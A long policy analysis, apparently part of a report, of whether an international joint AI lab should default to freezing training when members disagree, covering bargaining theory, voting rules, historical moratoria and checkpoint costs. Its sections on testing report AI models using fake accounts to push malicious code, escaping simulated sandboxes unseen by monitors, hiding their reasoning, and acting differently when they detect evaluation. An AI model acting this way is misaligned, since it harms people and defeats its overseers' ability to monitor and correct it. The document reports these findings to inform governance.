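Nash avoided this problem by assuming that each bargainer knows the other's preferences. He also took the disagreement payoffs as given, but the economists Esteban and Sakovics point out that these payoffs are meant to result from what the parties do after negotiations fail. During a freeze, Go's members might start a national project, and Wait's members might respond with export controls on chips. Both sides would have to predict these moves before judging an offer, and their predictions would also depend on any rival that could use the delay to narrow the lab's lead.

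Nash also assumes that neither side can affect the other's welfare without its consent, an assumption that fits AI badly. If Go resumed training alone after dissolution, Wait would still be exposed to any harm the model caused but would have no vote on its safeguards. Wait's disagreement payoff could then be much worse than −10.

Preferences can also change as the work proceeds. *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision* models two partners who work on a project and jointly choose its size. As the project progresses, the more efficient partner wants a smaller project and the less efficient one a larger project. Members of a lab could likewise agree on the size of a training run at the start and disagree about it halfway through, even if the tests found nothing alarming.

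The blocs may not hold together. Go, made up of A and B, needs only one more vote to win, so it can ignore D and E, the two most cautious members. Suppose a freeze would last three months, C's ideal delay is two months, and D and E want six. If C, D and E vote together for six months, they have no reason to accept less than the three months that the freeze would give them. But C considers a one-month delay no worse than a three-month delay, since each is one month away from its ideal. A and B can propose one month and win with C's support. Because of C's preferences, D and E get a delay two months shorter than the freeze.

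So far the blocs have bargained only over the length of the delay. If they can also pay each other, the default may have less effect on the delay and more on the size of the payment. Nash showed that, when money is a good measure of both sides' payoffs, his solution gives them equal profits. Suppose Wait cares twice as much as before, so it loses 2 points for every month above or below six. A six-month delay is then worth 12 points to Wait, while Go loses only 6, so a deal is possible even under continuation. Wait pays Go 9 points, and each bloc ends up 3 points better off than without a deal. Under a 12-month freeze the blocs also agree on six months, but Wait pays only 3 points.

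Members of a joint lab could compensate each other with computing time, contracts or a larger share of the votes. Governments may find such trades difficult if they believe the disputed model could cause a catastrophe, or if they can't defend the trades to their voters. The more these obstacles limit trades, the more the default affects the delay itself.

### When yesterday's decision becomes the default

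The delay example covers one negotiation, but a lab's members would negotiate repeatedly. A rule they adopted one year could become the default the next, and this can trap them in a policy that most of them no longer want.

Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, found this pattern in German federalism and in the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. It arises when a central body needs all, or nearly all, of its member governments to agree before it can act. When they negotiate the arrangement, failure to agree leaves each government free to act alone, so none has to accept a bad deal. Once the arrangement exists, failure to agree usually leaves the current policy in force. A single government that benefits from the policy can then keep it, even if circumstances have changed and every other government wants to replace it.

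The Community's farm policy was Scharpf's main European example. France wanted access to the other members' food markets, and Germany wanted to keep its high farm prices. Their compromise opened the markets and guaranteed high prices, which encouraged farmers to produce far more than people bought. Subsidies rose from over 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, about 65% of all Community spending. The policy survived because reform required every member's agreement.

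Part of the reason was that governments didn't bargain as single actors. Scharpf argued that farm ministers had every incentive to treat the policy as free, because the Community paid for it. Finance ministers in countries that paid in more than they received had good reason to object. If a lab's members sent their science ministers to vote on training runs, the votes might not reflect what their finance or defence ministers wanted.

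A different default eventually forced a limited change. By 1984 the Community was running out of money, and raising its revenue also required unanimity. This gave leverage to Britain and Germany, the two large net contributors, because without an agreement there would be no extra money. The members agreed on milk quotas and reduced some of the payments at their borders, but Germany soon gave its farmers national subsidies to make up for their losses.

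Scharpf's argument is better at explaining why the farm policy lasted than why the members chose it, since Germany had supported it from the beginning. The trap is also weaker if members can leave. Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant policy changes partly by threatening to leave, although the threat would be less credible from a country that depended heavily on the Community. In a joint lab, it would work best for members that could train frontier models alone.

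Members who foresee the trap may try to avoid it by rejecting sensible decisions. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, modelled two players who repeatedly choose between two policies while their preferences change. The current policy stays in force until both agree to switch. Each player therefore considers both what it wants today and how its vote will affect the next negotiation.

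Suppose a test produces an alarming result during a training run, and both blocs want to pause the run for a month. Go would gain 2 points from that pause. By the next month, Go may want to resume while Wait wants to stay paused, and Go would lose 3 points from a second month. If the pause lasts until both blocs agree to end it, Go will refuse to pause if it thinks the chance of that disagreement is above two-thirds. The run then continues even though both blocs wanted the one-month pause. If the pause ended automatically after a month, Go would accept it.

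Dziuda and Loeper found that this caution reinforces itself. When players expect more disagreement, the current policy is likely to last longer, so each defends its preferred policy more stubbornly and they disagree even more often. In the version published in 2016, they showed that patient players can reach complete gridlock even with almost identical preferences. Requiring more players to agree makes the problem worse. The problem disappears under simple majority rule in their model, because one player holds the deciding vote and can reverse any decision later. In MacAskill's proposed lab, the United States would be in this position for training but not for deployment.

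A rule that favours caution can also backfire. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, making it easier to switch to a policy than to switch back can lead players to choose that policy less often. If a lab could halt a run by simple majority but needed two-thirds to resume it, members with moderate views might vote against a halt they would have supported if it were easier to undo.

Governments face the same choice in their budgets. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes mandatory spending, which continues until legislators change the law, from discretionary spending, and studies how the rules for each affect two parties whose priorities change over time. In a simpler setting, where two parties divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own side, both can expect to do better if spending on the public good continues by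 default, probably because the mandatory programme protects whichever party is out of power. This requires that the parties are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences aren't too far apart.

Dziuda and Loeper conclude that their results support sunset clauses, which make a decision expire on a set date. Romer and Rosenthal give a reason to be cautious about these clauses, because if a programme expires and the fallback is zero, whoever controls the proposals can threaten the others with losing it entirely. Dziuda and Loeper's model leaves out this power because its players only choose between two fixed policies.

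Both effects could occur in a joint lab. If approval for a training run expired every three months, members would have less reason to fear being trapped by a vote to continue. But if A alone drafted the renewals, it could attach its own terms to each one, and members that needed the run would have to accept them. Letting every member propose an alternative before the approval expired would reduce A's advantage without making the approval permanent.

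## The case for a freeze and the objections to it

The two-bloc example represented a freeze only as a number of months. A real lab has many activities, so its founders would have to specify which ones a freeze stops. A broader freeze leaves fewer risks, but the members lose more while they argue.

### What a freeze stops and what it spares

Suppose the treaty stopped only the disputed run in the five-member lab. The lab's managers could then start a similar one under an approval they already had, and C, D and E would have gained very little. If the treaty stopped everything, nobody could test the model the members were arguing about. A sensible scope is somewhere in between:

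| Activity | Under a freeze | Where the line is hard to draw |
|---|---|---|
| The current run | Stops at a saved checkpoint | Testing the checkpoint also uses the chips |
| New runs | Stop above a stated amount of computation | Several small runs can add up to a large one |
| Deployment outside the lab | No new release | Some models are already in use |
| Internal use | Stops for the disputed model | The lab's programmers may already rely on it |
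| Safety research | Continues | Tests can cause harm, and the research can make the model more capable |
| Security fixes | Continue | Some fixes need a little more training |

Internal use is the easiest of these to overlook because nothing visibly leaves the lab. The American company Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that its own Claude models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic thinks such a catastrophe is less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company. A freeze that only blocked public release would still allow the use that Anthropic considers more dangerous.

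The exemption for safety research carries risks too. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

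The institute then imposed a small freeze on itself by pausing its riskiest hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the three conditions the institute set for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. By 1 October it had met the conditions and could resume most of the work. The pause is a good model for a treaty because it had a narrow scope and clear conditions for ending it. But it was much easier to manage than a joint lab's freeze would be, since a single organisation decided when to stop and when to restart.

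### Switching off a model already in use

If the members refuse to release a model, nobody outside the lab loses anything they already had. But once hospitals, companies and the lab's own engineers depend on a model, shutting it down suddenly disrupts their work, and some of them won't have a replacement ready. Many of these users may live in countries with no vote in the lab.

Switching a model off after release also achieves less than withholding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, developed a method for checking whether decision-makers understand an AI system well enough to deploy it. They tried it on an imaginary company that uses an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. If the agent turned out to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursued its own aims, the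 company could take it down. They examined three problems with the timing of a takedown: the gap between detection and response, growth in the agent's capabilities in the meantime, and code that is already in products. Taking down the agent would not remove its code from robots the company had already sold.

However, a deployed model has a track record. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI systems, based its confidence in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Nobody can collect this kind of evidence about a model that has never been released.

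It would therefore make sense for a freeze to block the release of new models but let a model already in use continue at its present level, with no new customers or permissions, while the members argued about whether to withdraw it. This would be too weak if the model were already causing serious harm, so the lab would also need somebody with the authority to switch it off in an emergency.

### The precautionary argument

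Nobody seems to have written out a full argument for making a freeze the default in a joint lab, but work on other irreversible decisions supplies most of the parts. It runs as follows:

1. Some steps in AI development are irreversible.
2. A stop is reversible.
3. Disagreement among informed members is a sign of danger.
4. So when informed members disagree, the lab should stop.

The classic account of why irreversibility matters is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area, such as a forest, before anyone knows how much it would be worth if left alone. Developing it is final, whereas leaving it alone keeps both options open. They showed that people who will learn more later should develop less now, even if they are indifferent to risk.

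The same reasoning applies to releasing a model's weights. Suppose that a release brings $10 billion in benefits in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the model is harmless and brings another $40 billion, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and costs $100 billion. The lab could do one of three things:

- **Release now.** The expected value is 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = $22 billion.
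- **Wait a year, find out which it is, and release only a harmless model.** The expected value is 0.8 × 40 = $32 billion.
- **Wait a year, learn nothing, and release it anyway.** The expected value is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = $12 billion.

Waiting can be a better decision than releasing now, even when releasing now looks good on its own. The $20 billion gap between the last two options is what economists call the quasi-option value, and it comes entirely from what the lab learns during the year. A lab that learns nothing loses $10 billion by waiting. If the lab could recall the weights, it would do better still by releasing them at once and withdrawing them if they proved harmful, which would be worth $10 billion + $32 billion = $42 billion.

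The premise about irreversible steps is therefore strongest for releasing weights and weaker for training. The members can delete a half-trained model as long as it stays on the lab's machines. Training becomes irreversible if a thief copies the weights, or if the model does damage outside the lab during a test, as Mythos 5 tried to do. Anthropic's risk report assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately, and a treaty could make the same distinction.

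The second premise is true in a technical sense, since engineers can restart a run from its checkpoint, though the idle chips cost money and a rival may catch up in the meantime. But the members may find it very hard to agree to restart. Under a freeze they need a two-thirds majority to resume, and those who preferred the stop have no reason to hurry.

### Is disagreement a sign of danger?

The best-known support for the third premise is *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) by the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg. They imagine several people who can each take some action alone, such as publishing dangerous research. All of them want what is best, but each has to estimate the action's value and may get it wrong. If anyone overestimates it badly enough, the action happens. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to make this mistake.

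Suppose a joint lab has five members, a proposed training run is bad, and each member independently has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it good. (This is the chance if the run's true value is −1 and the members' errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.) If any member could go ahead alone, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

But a rule that lets one member block everyone else has the opposite fault. If the run is good and each member has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it bad, the most pessimistic member will stop it 58% of the time. Voting rules between these extremes divide the errors differently. The table gives each member one vote, so that a two-thirds majority means four of the five:

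| Rule | A bad run goes ahead | A good run stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can go ahead | 58% | 0.01% |
| Four votes needed to stop (continuation) | 18% | 0.3% |
| Simple majority | 3% | 3% |
| Four votes needed to continue (freeze) | 0.3% | 18% |
| Any member can block | 0.01% | 58% |

If good and bad runs are equally common, a freeze is better than continuation whenever allowing a bad run does more harm than stopping a good one. Compared with a simple majority vote, a freeze prevents about three more bad runs in every hundred but stops 15 more good ones, so it is better only if allowing a bad run is more than five times as harmful as stopping a good one. People who fear a catastrophe will think the harm is easily that large.

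The calculation also shows a flaw in the third premise. A vote of three members judging the run good and two judging it bad is about five times as likely if the run is good as if it is bad. If the two were equally likely at the start, the vote leaves a 16% chance that the run is bad. That chance may well be too high, but it indicates uncertainty more than danger. Whether the uncertainty justifies a stop depends on how bad the worst outcome is.

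Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg don't recommend a freeze either. They suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the rest of the group thinks, for instance by acting only if most of the others would. In the five-member lab, the result depends on whether one counts votes or governments. A and B want to continue and have 60% of the votes, but the other three governments want to halt. The votes reflect money, which isn't necessarily a guide to how much each government knows about AI.

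The model also assumes that members judge independently and vote honestly. D might want a delay because its companies are behind, in which case its disagreement would be less alarming. All five members might also share the same mistake if they relied on the same test results, which would make their agreement less reassuring.

Experts' disagreements about AI are often about what the evidence means. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), researchers at UK AISI interviewed experts, who disagreed about whether some kinds of test evidence were meaningful at all. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If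 a treaty froze training whenever members disagreed about a threshold, a dispute like this could stop a run that everybody considered safe.

### When waiting is worth the cost

A simple rule puts these considerations together. The lab should wait if

p × q × L > the cost of waiting

where p is the chance of disaster if the lab goes ahead, q is the chance that waiting reveals the danger and averts it, and L is the loss. In the example of the released weights, p is 20%, q is 100% and L is $100 billion. The left side is $20 billion and waiting costs $10 billion, so the lab should wait.

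Suppose that the members of a joint lab put the chance of disaster at 2%, the chance that a stop would reveal and avert it at 50%, and the loss at $10 trillion. Then

0.02 × 0.5 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

and a stop is worth making if it costs less than that. The cost includes idle chips, benefits that arrive late and any lead the lab loses to its rivals. All three inputs are invented, and the result changes in proportion to each of them. If a stop had only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, it would be worth $20 billion. If the members could learn nothing from it, it would be worth nothing, however dangerous the model was.

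The rule also affects how long a freeze should last. The first weeks of testing will probably find the most obvious problems, and later weeks will find less. If the first month has a 30% chance of revealing the danger and each further month adds five percentage points, the first month is worth $60 billion and each later month is worth $10 billion. At a cost of $20 billion a month, the lab should stop for one month and then resume. But a freeze lasts as long as the members disagree, even if no one is still learning anything.

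A proposal in Forethought's series of notes comes closer to what the rule recommends. The United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed certain capability thresholds, and would convene other countries to draft treaties. The pause is for negotiation, though, and it is unclear from the note whether enforcement and the technical details would work.

The rule breaks down for members who believe the disaster would be human extinction. If L has no upper limit, even a tiny chance of averting the disaster justifies waiting forever. Those members would have to ask whether waiting could itself lead to extinction, for example because a less careful rival built the AI first.

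### What tests would find during a stop

The value of a freeze therefore depends heavily on q, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that 50% is optimistic. In October, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

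Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

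More access doesn't necessarily settle the matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR a great deal of private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the data had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also kept most of the evidence METR found most informative out of the published version. A joint lab's members would own the lab, so they could insist on seeing everything, but they might still interpret the data differently. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

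UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about monitoring in December. Developers often use one AI model to watch another by checking its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when instructed to. It adds that other methods can't yet fully replace written reasoning. The underlying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says some of these changes were faster than the researchers had expected.

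The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take such a student six minutes. The article also describes an experiment in which the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

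The 45% figure sounds worse than it is because it leaves out the 64% of test episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The results also don't show how often a model would attempt this without being told to.

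Another problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In its own audits, Anthropic checked whether this awareness affected what the model did. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it did in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it makes models behave better, good results from a month of tests could be misleading.

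Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the July incident, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have realised they were in a test. C, D and E could easily have the same argument with A and B after a month's freeze, and both sides could cite the same results.

Investigation can still uncover a great deal. After the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The findings came out about three months after the incident, so a freeze of plausible length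 can be long enough to produce useful answers. But the researchers knew what to look for because the model had already misbehaved.

The evidence partly supports a freeze and partly counts against it. If tests are poor, the members can't rule out that a model is dangerous, which raises their estimate of p and makes going ahead less attractive. But poor tests also lower q, so a stop reveals less, and they make a freeze hard to end, because cautious members can reasonably respond to any good result by saying the test might have missed something.

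How the lab uses the time may matter more than how much time it has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that researchers need to produce far more concrete evidence before anyone can verify safety claims. A freeze with money, staff and computing power set aside for such research would have a higher q than one in which all work stopped. This is a good reason to exempt safety research from the freeze, despite the risks.

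### The risks of stopping

The legal scholar Sunstein made the best-known objection to precautionary arguments in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should avoid any action that might cause serious harm, even without proof that it will. Sunstein argues that this gives no guidance, because inaction might cause serious harm too. Requiring years of tests for a new medicine protects some patients if the drug is harmful, but if it works, others die waiting for it. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and waiting. It seems to give an answer only because people notice the vivid risks and neglect the rest.

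A freeze could also do harm. The disputed model might have helped to develop medicines or to find security flaws before criminals did. The lab's rivals don't have to stop, and they may take fewer precautions. These losses can be as irreversible as those from an accident, but they are harder to see because nobody can identify the patient whom an unreleased model would have saved.

Sunstein's objection applies mainly to stopping automatically, without weighing the downsides. He supports special care about catastrophes, particularly when nobody can estimate how likely they are. The break-even rule takes the downsides of stopping into account, at least if the members include the harm from delay.

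One response is a narrower freeze. Another note in Forethought's series argues that an international project should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while encouraging those that help people handle risks, such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Such a freeze might stop the lab from using a disputed model to build its successor but still let doctors consult it. The author isn't sure that this is technically possible. Current models are general, and one that reasons well about medicine is likely to reason well about AI too.

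Companies have faced a similar choice. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for dropping commitments from the third version of its responsible scaling policy to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, so a developer may stop without a binding rule. A joint lab's members would find it much harder to drop an inconvenient freeze, because they would have to amend the treaty. This makes the commitment more credible but also increases the harm from a badly designed freeze.

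### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission has kept a freeze in place for four decades. Its members can change catch limits only with three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 they voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The same decision required the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider setting other limits.

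The review didn't end the moratorium. The Commission's scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994. But the members couldn't agree on an inspection system to go with it, and have never used the method to set a commercial limit. In 2006 they voted 33 to 32 to declare the moratorium no longer necessary, but changing the limits required a three-quarters majority, so they stayed at zero. If the rules had instead required three-quarters to keep the moratorium, the same votes would have ended it.

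Some states found ways around the moratorium on commercial whaling. A member of the International Whaling Commission can exempt itself from a change by objecting within 90 days. Norway did so, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection under American pressure and went on killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify for that exemption. In 2018 the Commission rejected, by 41 votes to 27, a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Japan left in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters.

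If a joint lab's freeze had a similar exemption for safety research, members who want the model would be tempted to describe more and more work as safety research. Limiting the computing power available for such research and sharing the results with all members would make this harder.

In other respects, a freeze on AI would differ from the moratorium:

- **Waiting helps whales directly.** Depleted populations can grow while nobody hunts them. A model doesn't become safer while it sits on a disk, so everything depends on what people learn about it.
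- **Scientists could say what a safe catch was.** Even so, the members couldn't agree to lift the moratorium. AI researchers have no accepted equivalent, which makes it harder still to agree that a freeze has done its job.
- **Most members lost little.** Few countries still had whaling industries in the 1980s, so the majority could keep the moratorium at almost no cost to themselves. All the members of a joint lab would be paying for the chips, and would feel more pressure to settle.
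- **The threshold would be lower.** A and B need only one more member to lift a freeze in the five-member lab. Supporters of whaling need dozens of states to change sides.

A joint lab's members couldn't use Norway's solution either. A state with its own ships can object and keep hunting while the others stop, but a joint lab has one training run, which its members must continue or stop together. A member that wanted to continue would have to leave and resume the run alone, so the treaty's rules on who may keep chips and checkpoints would strongly affect how long a freeze could last.

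## What it costs to stop a training run and start it again

A freeze on training is reversible only if the lab can later continue the run from where it stopped. Engineers do this routinely, and a single stop and restart costs a large lab very little. A long freeze is expensive because the lab keeps paying for chips that aren't training anything, and better training methods gradually reduce the value of the stored run.

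### What a checkpoint contains

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, and adjust the weights slightly. To continue a run exactly, engineers need a checkpoint with everything the next step depends on:

- **The weights**, which engineers also call parameters.
- **The optimiser state.** The optimiser is the part of the software that decides how far to adjust each weight. A common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, of the recent gradients (the calculated effects of small changes), and v, of their squares. It changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. Without these averages, the first adjustments after a restart would be poorly scaled.
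- **The position in the data**, so that the run doesn't repeat or skip anything.
- **The step number and random seeds.** The step number matters because engineers change the size of the adjustments on a schedule. The seeds are the numbers from which the software generates its random choices, such as the order of the data.

In a common setup, each parameter takes up 14 bytes: two for the working copy of the weight, four for a more precise copy and four for each of the two averages. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs

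10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

and everything else in the checkpoint is tiny by comparison. A storage system that accepts one terabyte a second could save it in 14 seconds. That is fast. In *PHOENIX* (2026), which tests a quicker way to recover from failures, saving a model with only 2.3 billion parameters took 8.9 seconds on 64 machines.

All the chips have to save their state from the same training step, or the saved parts won't be consistent with each other. The simplest method is to halt training while each machine writes its part to shared storage. The machines can also copy the state into their own memory and write it to storage while training continues.

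To resume, engineers reserve working machines, start the software, reconnect the chips to each other and load the checkpoint. Reconnecting the chips can be the slowest part. *FFTrainer* (2025), another study of recovery, cites a case in which reconnecting 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds. Loading the checkpoint took only tens of seconds, but couldn't begin until the connections were ready.

### Runs already stop every few hours

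A training run on thousands of chips is fragile because the chips work in step, so one failure can halt them all. The American company Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to *MoFa* (2025), the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If chips failed at the same rate in the five-member lab, its run on 100,000 chips would stop about 47 times a day. Newer hardware may be more reliable, but a lab must still be able to restart quickly to finish a run of this size.

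Each failure destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, that is 15 minutes of work on average, or 4,096 chip-hours for Llama 3. *Checkmate* (2025) estimates that the repeated work could have cost up to $15 million over the whole run. On these assumptions, repeating the work would have used about 8% of the run's chip time.

Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time away from training. Engineers use a standard formula, the Young/Daly model, to balance the two:

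best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes 14 seconds and failures come three hours apart, the best interval between checkpoints is about nine minutes. Real runs often save less frequently. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analysed training on 504 chips, where checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart during one stage. In 23 cases where a run ended abnormally, the average loss was 0.98 hours of work.

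Some of those 23 endings were deliberate. When operators ended a run shortly after a checkpoint, they lost only three to six minutes of work, compared with two to three hours for some unexpected failures. A freeze would also be deliberate, so the engineers could save a checkpoint first and lose almost no work. Even if restarting all 100,000 chips took a full hour, it would cost about $274,000 at current rental prices.

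Restarting after several months would probably be harder than restarting after a crash, because in that time machines fail, engineers update software, and people forget how the run worked. The lab could make restarting easier by storing the exact training software and data with the checkpoint, and by testing that it can resume from the checkpoint before using the chips for anything else.

### The price of idle chips

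At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over 30 days. Current prices are higher. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

A frontier lab would probably use newer chips, which cost more but do more work. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices for two of them, Nvidia's B200 and B300. These "implied" prices may not be directly comparable with the H100 rental prices.

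| Chip and type of price | Price per chip-hour | 100,000 chips idle for a day | Idle for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $2.00 | $4.8 million | $144 million |
| H100, actual rentals | $2.74 | $6.6 million | $197 million |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $8.5 million | $254 million |
| B200, implied | $9.52 | $22.8 million | $685 million |
| B300, implied | $10.85 | $26.0 million | $781 million |

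The last two rows overstate the difference between the chips, because a lab would need fewer B200s or B300s for the same run.

Rental prices already include the owner's costs for electricity, buildings and depreciation (the loss of value as chips age), so adding these separately would count them twice. A lab that owned its chips would pay these costs directly. Suppose each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, and lasted five years. Depreciation on 100,000 chips would then be $66 million over 30 days. If the chips and their cooling needed 140 megawatts at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add $7 million. Idle chips use less power, but the lab's electricity contract might require it to pay for the full amount anyway.

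These invented figures come to $73 million, well below the $197 million it would cost to rent H100s. But an owner that leaves its chips idle also gives up the rent it could have charged, so the market price is the better measure of what the freeze wastes.

The chips' remaining life also matters, because newer hardware keeps getting cheaper for the same performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, which means the same computation costs about 23% less after a year. Market prices don't always follow this trend. For example, the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, rose during the last week of November.

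A large company would notice the cost of 100,000 idle chips but could manage it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That is about $109 million a day, or 17 times the daily cost of 100,000 idle H100s. The idle chips would cost far less than the $20 billion a month assumed in the earlier example of when to end a freeze. If a freeze costs that much, most of the loss must come from delayed benefits or a shrinking lead.

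### Other work for the chips and staff

The loss is $197 million only if the chips sit idle. If the lab rented out 80,000 of them at $2 an hour each for the 30 days, it would earn $115 million and reduce its loss to $82 million. It might struggle to find customers at short notice, particularly if it didn't know when it would need the chips back. It would also have to keep them from accessing its own models.

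Switching chips between jobs is technically possible. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Chinese system, WeChat-YATT, that tries to save an extra checkpoint when online services need the chips it is using for training. It can later resume training on a different number of chips. A joint lab could similarly use its chips during a pause to run models that its members had already approved.

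It could also use them for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If the lab already had 100,000 chips for experiments and added the 100,000 from the frozen run, its software would improve 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast. This would make up for some of what the lab loses in the freeze, but C, D and E might object if the experiments helped the lab build more capable models. Limiting the chips to safety research would avoid that objection, though the lab might not have enough useful safety experiments to use all the chips.

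Staff can also switch to other work. After several of its models took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Its pretraining researchers, who work on the first stage of training, took on safeguard and security work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

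This worked for a company that expected to resume. In a joint lab, nobody would know whether or when the members would agree, so researchers might leave for rivals that were still training models. There seem to be no published figures on departures during a training pause, so this risk is hard to estimate. Losing even a few people who understood the run could delay a restart more than any technical problem.

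Freezing a model's use is cheaper than freezing its training, because the lab can use its chips for other work. Anthropic, for example, plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The company loses some time but doesn't have to leave any chips idle.

### Guarding the stored run

The lab also has to protect the checkpoint for as long as the freeze lasts. At 14 terabytes, it would fit on a single large hard disk, and a thief who only wanted to run the model would need just the working copy of the weights, about two terabytes. The thief could probably also continue training without the optimiser state, after a short period in which the software rebuilt the optimiser's averages.

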